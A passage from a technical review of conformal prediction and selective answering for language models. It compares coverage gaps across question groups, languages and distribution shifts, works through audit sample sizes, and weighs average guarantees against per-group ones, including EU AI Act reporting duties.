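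Salem and colleagues don't report the error rate among hard questions, but it can be estimated for Qwen from their other numbers. Difficulty is defined by Qwen's own score, so when the cutoff is set to answer 85% of questions, Qwen answers all the easy and medium ones and a little over half of the hard ones. For the average error rate to rise from 7.0% to 9.9% under the harder mix, about 20% of the answers to hard questions must be wrong. That is twice the 10% limit, even though the average error rate under the original mix is three points below the limit.

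The grouping is circular in the same way as Ye and colleagues' verifier-based groups, since the hard third consists of the questions with the lowest confidence. But the system chose to answer these questions, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell that it came from the weakest group.

### Protection by abstaining

With separate cutoffs for each difficulty level, violations were 0% for Qwen and Llama, but the system declined every hard question because no cutoff passed when Salem and colleagues calibrated on hard questions alone. Qwen's average error rate with separate cutoffs was 3.4%, about what we would expect if it answered only easy and medium questions.

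Their own method adds a fallback. It sets a cutoff for each difficulty level and another for the questions left over, and it divides the 5% chance of failure among all of them. A question first meets the cutoff for its own level and, if it fails there, the more general one. In the test with matching mixes, this gave:

| Model | Participation, single cutoff | Participation, hierarchical method | Average error rate, hierarchical method | Splits above 10%, hierarchical method |
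|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 48% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 48% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 8% | 2.5% | 3% |

Error rates this far below 10% suggest that the hierarchical method succeeds mostly by answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues checked this by tightening the single cutoff until it answered as few questions as the hierarchical method. With matching mixes, the worst group then exceeded the limit in 1.0% to 2.4% of splits under either method. With the harder mix, the two methods tied for Qwen and Llama, and the hierarchical one was somewhat better for Gemma (5.4% against 8.6%). The hierarchical method's advantage is that its calibration produces a safe answer rate automatically, whereas the single cutoff had to be tightened to match that rate.

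When a single cutoff is set so that the system answers 48% of questions, it answers the easy third, some of the medium third and almost none of the hard third. The system then makes few errors on hard questions because it rarely answers them. The worst-group measure ignores any group in which the system answers nothing, so a developer who reports it should also report the share of questions answered in each group.

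When a model is weak enough, the same caution makes it abstain on almost every question. On MMLU-Pro, where Qwen and Gemma get more than 56% of questions wrong, both models answered none under a single cutoff. Mistakes in the calibration labels also increase abstention. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the ARC labels at random, the share of questions Qwen answered under a single cutoff fell from 85% to 57%, because the extra apparent errors made every cutoff look riskier.

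### Unfamiliar questions

The harder ARC mix contained the same kinds of question as the calibration set, in different proportions. A cutoff can do much worse on a kind of question that was missing from the calibration set. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen only on easy questions and tested it only on hard ones, using another model to determine difficulty, 23.3% of its answers were wrong.

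In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with a more careful cutoff rule. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on multiple-choice tasks such as sorting news and answering science questions. They then checked candidate cutoffs from the strictest to the most permissive, using data not used to propose them, and stopped at the first failure. This removes the extra chances to pass by luck. The limit was again 10%, with 90% confidence.

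They then applied the cutoffs to nine changed test sets, with three training runs of each model, which makes 27 tests per model. The runs share test questions, so the 27 results aren't independent:

| Confidence score | Qwen3-0.6B: tests above 10% | Qwen3-0.6B: average error rate | Qwen3-4B: tests above 10% | Qwen3-4B: average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 5 of 27 | 7.7% |
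| Learned score | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 3 of 27 | 4.8% |

The learned score also uses the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. Including the number of options probably helps because a probability of 60% means something different with four options than with 77.

Even the learned score failed badly on MMLU. In simulated streams of questions that switched to MMLU partway through, the larger model answered 67% of the MMLU questions and got 16.0% of those answers wrong. The smaller model answered 18% and got 27.3% wrong. The error rate exceeded the limit in nearly every stream.

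The tasks most obviously unlike the calibration data caused no such errors. On bank customers' requests with 77 options and financial tweets with 20, both models lost confidence and abstained every time. Saeed and colleagues note that knowledge questions can resemble the calibration data while the model answers them wrongly with high confidence, so it doesn't abstain. Changing the proportions of news topics also did little harm. Average error rates stayed between 5.4% and 8.6% because the models were accurate on the topics that became more common.

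Answer sets also lose coverage when the subject changes. Kumar and colleagues had reported 83% coverage for one hand-picked pair of exam subjects. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calibrated on one MMLU subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. They did this for 16 open models, mostly older ones such as Llama 2 and Falcon. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers.

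The low extremes are stronger evidence than the medians. Every two subjects are paired in both directions, and if one needs a looser cutoff than the other, coverage will be too low in one direction and too high in the other. About half the pairs would therefore fall below 90% even if the shortfalls and excesses balanced out. But with nearly 600 questions per subject on average, chance would typically move a pair's coverage by only about 2 points, so it can't explain coverage far below the target. Lin and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new subject, raised the median coverage of every model but also made the sets somewhat larger.

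A guarantee can also fail when the prompt changes but the questions don't. When Salem and colleagues changed Qwen's prompt to ask for explicit reasoning but kept the old cutoff, the error rate among its answers rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating lowered the error rate to 6.7% but also cut the share of questions Qwen answered from 67% to 36%. The same prompt change lowered the error rate for Llama and Gemma.

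In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the models' weights between calibration and use. Average coverage on MMLU-Pro across eight models fell from 90.2% to 63.9%. A developer who sees coverage drop after launch should check for changes to the prompt and the model's settings before concluding that users are asking harder questions.

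## How the gaps compare and what they mean for a deployed guarantee

Two numbers make the shortfalls in different studies easier to compare: the coverage gap, and the ratio of a group's failure rate to the rate that the target allows. If a filter promises 80% and a group gets 65%, the gap is 15 points and the group fails 35/20 = 1.75 times as often as promised. Every row below uses a single cutoff for all groups:

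| Study and task | Worst group | Target | Overall coverage | Worst-group coverage | Gap (points) | Actual / allowed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, image captions | Hardest fifth | 97% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 11.8 | 4.9 |
| Ye and colleagues, GSM8K | Hardest fifth | 90% | 90.4% | 56.4% | 33.6 | 4.4 |
| Ye and colleagues, GSM8K | Hardest fifth | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 15.1 | 4.0 |
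| Vangala and Navya, news topics | Somali | 90% | 90.2% | 77.5% | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Zerva and Martins, quantile regression | Tamil to English | 90% | 90.9% | 79.3% | 10.7 | 2.1 |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues, Mistral | Landmarks | 95% | 95.0% | 90.6% | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues, Gemma | Artworks | 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 14.9 | 1.7 |
| Ye and colleagues, TriviaQA | Hard questions | 80% | 80.0% | 65.1% | 14.9 | 1.7 |
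| Yao and colleagues, voice requests | Khmer | 90% | 91% | 84% | 6 | 1.6 |
| Noh and colleagues, medical answers | High risk index | 80% | 80% | 73% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues, Mistral | Landmarks | 80% | 80.1% | 73.3% | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Noh and colleagues, biographies | Fewest page views | 80% | 81% | 74% | 6 | 1.3 |

The overall figures for Zerva and Martins, Rubashevskii and colleagues, and Noh and colleagues are plain averages of the group figures. The comparison omits two biography studies because Liu and Wu report errors without their direction, and Cherian and colleagues show their errors only in a plot. Selective answering has no coverage figure, but in Salem and colleagues' test with extra hard questions, Qwen's estimated error rate on the questions it answered was about twice the limit.

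Groups can rank differently by coverage gap than by the ratio of actual to allowed failures. The hardest GSM8K problems at a 95% target and Gemma's answers about artworks at an 80% target both have gaps of about 15 points. Users see more failures on artworks, 35% against 20%, but the GSM8K guarantee is less accurate relative to its target, because failures are four times the allowed rate, compared with 1.7 times for artworks.

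### Stricter promises

A stricter target usually reduces failures in every group, but not necessarily by the same proportion. When Rubashevskii and colleagues raised the target for Mistral from 80% to 95%, the allowed failure rate fell by three quarters, from 20% to 5%. The failure rate for landmarks fell by about 65%, from 26.7% to 9.4%. The gap between the landmark rate and the allowed rate therefore shrank from 6.7 to 4.4 percentage points, while the ratio between them rose from 1.3 to 1.9.

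This can happen because a stricter filter first removes false claims with middling confidence. The remaining failures come from very confident errors, so a group with many such errors makes up a growing share of the failures. With 300 texts about landmarks, the increase in the ratio is suggestive rather than certain.

Another reason is that no group can fail more than 100% of the time, so the ratio can't exceed 1/α. That ceiling is 3.3 for a 70% target and 20 for a 95% target. The α/p limit also caps the ratio at 1/p, which is 5 for a group with a fifth of the prompts.

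Ye and colleagues' results show both effects:

| Target | GSM8K gap, hardest fifth | GSM8K ratio | Simulation ratio, hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 points | 4.0 | – |
| 90% | 34 points | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 85% | 57 points | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 62 points | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 62 points | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 60 points | 3.0 | 2.4 |

In the simulation, the ratio rises steadily as the target gets stricter. On GSM8K, it peaks at the 85% target. It nearly reaches its ceiling of 5 there because the hardest fifth of questions accounts for about 90% of all failures. In Noh and colleagues' biographies, the ratio stays between 1.2 and 1.3 at all three targets. A developer therefore can't predict the ratio at a 95% target from a test at 80%.

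### Why there is no typical gap

A failure means something different in each study, so averaging the rows in the first table would not give a typical gap. For TriviaQA, it means the answer set contains no correct answer, and some of those sets are empty. For artworks, it means the user reads at least one claim that GPT-4o marked false. When GPT-4o's labels differed from those of human checkers, it had usually marked a true claim false, so the real failure rate for artworks may be below 35%.

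The number of groups also matters, because the lowest coverage among 51 languages will usually owe more to chance than the lowest among three page-view bands. The filters also kept very different amounts of text. Gemma's filter kept 19% of claims about artworks, while the filter in Noh and colleagues' biography test kept 2% of claims overall and still missed its target for little-known people.

In nearly all the studies, coverage is above the target for some groups and below it for others, as with Gemma's texts about movies (88%) and artworks (65%).

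The group that falls short varies much more. Among the same eight categories, it was Landmarks for Mistral and Artworks for Gemma. Rarity doesn't predict the size of the gap, since famous artworks had a far larger gap than the least-viewed people.

The confidence score seems to matter more. In Zerva and Martins' test, switching from quantile regression to heteroscedastic regression cut the largest shortfall for any language pair from 10.7 points to 3.8. A developer who finds a gap should therefore try a different score before concluding that the subject is too hard for the model.

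### One user, twenty questions

Suppose a service promises 90% coverage, but coverage is only 65% for questions about one country's employment law. Most users rarely ask about that topic, but a human resources officer in that country asks about little else. The officer's failure rate is therefore about 35%, which is 3.5 times the 10% implied by the promise.

If the officer asks twenty such questions and the failures are independent:

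| | Coverage of 90% | Coverage of 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 2 | 7 |
| Chance of no failures | 12% | 0.02% |
| Chance of two failures or fewer | 68% | 1.2% |
| Chance of seven failures or more | 0.2% | 58% |

Real failures are probably not independent, because one confident misconception can cause several wrong answers on the same subject. This dependence makes the number of failures less predictable, but the expected number is still seven.

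The service can still meet its guarantee if these questions make up less than about 29% of the traffic. The officer can't detect the problem from the answers without checking them.

### When the stakes are highest in the weak group

The average guarantee counts every failure equally. Suppose 2% of prompts concern drug interactions, and a failure there does 50 times as much harm as one elsewhere. Two systems both fail on 10% of prompts overall, but the first fails at 10% in every group, while the second fails on 35% of the drug-interaction prompts and 9.5% of the rest. The second system causes 2.2 times as much total harm, even though both meet the same 90% guarantee.

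Studies of medical prediction suggest that this concern arises in practice, though they don't involve language models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that a single cutoff with a 90% target covered 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those aged 60 and over, the group at highest risk. Separate cutoffs by sex and age brought coverage to 90% in both groups, but the system then passed 71% of the oldest group to a clinician, up from 59%.

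Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Alzheimer's forecasts, where coverage for patients with high genetic risk or severe disease averaged 6.1 points below the target.

For language models, the evidence is weaker. In Noh and colleagues' medical test, coverage was too low for answers whose wording scored as risky on an index, but the index doesn't measure how much harm a wrong answer would do. A better test would compare coverage across questions that clinicians had rated by the consequences of an error.

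### How many labelled prompts an audit needs

To check a group, a developer needs enough labelled prompts to distinguish a real shortfall from bad luck. Let p₀ be the promised coverage and p₁ the true coverage in the group. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the required number is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

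The last column below assumes that the group makes up 1.5% of traffic, like the least-viewed band in Cherian and colleagues' biographies:

| Promised coverage | True coverage | Groups tested | Labelled prompts needed per group | Random prompts needed to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1 | about 70 | about 4,700 |
| 90% | 80% | 20 | about 140 | about 9,300 |
| 80% | 70% | 1 | about 110 | about 7,300 |
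| 90% | 85% | 1 | about 250 | about 16,700 |

Testing twenty groups takes more prompts per group because each test must be stricter to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

A random sample of 1,000 prompts contains about 15 from a group that makes up 1.5% of prompts. With 15 prompts, the standard error of the group's estimated coverage is nearly 8 percentage points, and a test would detect a 10-point gap only about one time in six. So a sample large enough to check the average guarantee provides almost no information about coverage for this group.

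The last column overstates the labelling work, because the developer can sort the traffic by topic and then label only prompts from the group. That works if the sorting is accurate and doesn't favour easy or clearly worded questions. The developer still needs a random sample for the overall figure.

Auditing a claim filter also takes less labelling than calibrating one, because the deleted claims don't need labels. In Rubashevskii and colleagues' test, the single cutoff left an average of 4.6 claims in each of Gemma's texts. At that average, auditing 70 texts means checking about 320 claims, which a few people could do by hand.

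### Groups too small for their own cutoff

A developer who finds a gap might give the group its own cutoff, but with a 90% target this requires at least nine calibration examples from that group. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove that this requirement applies to any fixed rule that uses only the group's own examples and must work for every possible data source.

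Applied to claim filtering, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take eight calibration answers without any false claims, and suppose the rule responds with a cutoff that allows some claims through.
2. Now imagine a pool of nine answers. Eight have no false claims, and the ninth has one whose confidence is just above that cutoff.
3. Shuffle the nine answers, use eight for calibration and treat the last as the new answer.
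4. With probability 1/9, the flawed answer is the new one. The rule then sees eight clean answers, chooses the lenient cutoff and fails.
5. A failure rate of 1/9 is 11.1%, which exceeds the allowed 10%.

The rule must therefore delete everything, even after eight perfect examples. With nine examples, the failure rate by the same argument is exactly 10%, which is allowed. A method that uses data from other groups can avoid the problem, but it then depends on how similar the groups are.

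Passing the minimum doesn't make the cutoff reliable. With nine examples, the cutoff is the most extreme of the nine scores. Coverage averages 90% across many such calibration sets, but about 13% of the sets give a cutoff with true coverage below 80%. With 18 examples, average coverage is nearly 95%, because the cutoff must be one of the observed scores and the method rounds in the safe direction. The method then removes more of the group's text than the guarantee requires.

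Separate cutoffs based on few examples can make coverage less equal across groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) tested a conventional classifier on twelve groups defined by race and education. With a single cutoff, coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate cutoffs raised coverage in the lowest group to 92.5%, but they also raised it in groups already above the target and widened the overall spread.

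As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues pooled calibration scores from several splits of the data and never let a group's forecast band be narrower than the shared one. At a 90% target, coverage for patients with two copies of the risk gene was 87% with the shared band, 56% with ordinary per-group calibration and 91% with the remedy. The remedy's band was about 45% wider than the shared one. These percentages come from only 45 patient visits, so the difference between 87% and 91% could be chance.

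### The case for an average guarantee

None of these gaps makes the average guarantee false. A provider can also check it with an ordinary random sample, without recording anyone's age, nationality or first language.

For some providers, average coverage is the right thing to control. If a shop refunds £20 for every wrong answer from its product assistant, the amount it pays depends on the total number of wrong answers, wherever they occur. Evening out coverage benefits the shop financially only if it also reduces failures or leaves more useful answers.

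A fitted cutoff that varies with difficulty sometimes makes the answers less useful by enlarging the answer sets. Ye and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the scores, a cutoff that varies with difficulty gives smaller sets than a single cutoff at the same average coverage. In their simulation, this held at a 90% target but not at looser ones. At 80%, the average set grew from 9.3 answers with the single cutoff to 10.4 with the fitted one, and at 55% it grew from 3.3 to 4.8. On GSM8K, however, the fitted cutoff gave much smaller sets at every target, so the shop should test both.

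The change can also have drawbacks for the group it is meant to help. In the revised version of Rubashevskii and colleagues' test, predicted cutoffs raised Gemma's coverage for artworks from 65% to 81% but reduced the share of claims that survived from 19% to 11%. Some users might prefer the longer text with more errors, especially if they plan to check it anyway.

Another argument for an average guarantee is that no list of groups is complete. A provider that guarantees coverage by subject may still fall short for beginners, for one dialect or for a specialty within medicine, and no useful method can protect every group that someone might name later. An average guarantee is at least clear, and the coverage it promises can be measured.

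This is a good defence of using an average guarantee, but a weaker one of advertising it to individuals. A customer who reads "90% reliable" will probably apply the number to their own questions. The provider knows that the number may be wrong for those questions, and the customer has no practical way to find out. The human resources officer would find a warning that the 90% may not hold for employment law more useful than the number itself.

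Providers can't guarantee coverage for every group, but they should still check the obvious ones. The provider of a legal assistant can report coverage by area of law, and the provider of a multilingual assistant can report it by language. Where the samples contain no correct answer, as for many of Azizi's questions, the provider can honestly promise only lower coverage for that group.

### Evidence on current models

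Most of the gaps in the first table come from models that are several generations old. The main exception is the Khmer gap, which comes from GPT-6 Luna. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested claim filtering on the same model. The model could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering, and the filter then deleted claims that matched the retrieved passages poorly.

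They used 60 questions from each of three datasets, calibrated on 30 and tested on the other 30, and repeated the split 100 times. Each dataset had its own cutoff, so this isn't a test of group gaps, but it does show how much a current model's coverage can depend on empty answers:

| Dataset, 90% target | Fully supported answers before filtering | Answers with any text left | Fully supported among those |
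|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 80% | 89% |
| Natural Questions | 65% | 51% | 85% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 74% | 89% |

Empty answers count as successes, so all of a filter's failures are among the answers that still contain text. If a filter has exactly 90% coverage and leaves text in 51% of answers, then 10/51 of those, or about 20%, contain an unsupported claim. The measured rate on Natural Questions was only 15%, because overall coverage was about 92%.

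That figure comes from roughly 30 non-empty answers, so its standard error is over 6 points. GPT-6 Luna also judged whether its own claims were supported, which could make the results look better than they are. Still, someone who receives text from this filter shouldn't assume that it is fully supported 90% of the time.

For current models, the best evidence of a coverage gap between groups comes from comparing languages in classification tasks. No published study appears to measure claim filtering by topic or popularity for a model as recent as GPT-6 Luna. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the gaps have closed, since Gemma was more accurate than Mistral but its coverage was less even.

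### Legal duties to report performance by group

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring this kind of reporting for some systems. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that state the expected level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is intended to be used on.

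The clause about groups of people could apply to a coverage shortfall for older patients or speakers of Somali. It doesn't obviously apply to a shortfall for questions about artworks or rare diseases, because those are groups of prompts. The clause about circumstances that affect accuracy fits those shortfalls better, at least once the provider knows about the gap. Neither clause sets a minimum coverage for any group or mentions conformal prediction.

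The duty also depends on how the system is used. An ordinary chatbot is generally not a high-risk system, but one that helps screen job applicants or prioritise emergency patients may be. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers should check which date now applies to their systems.
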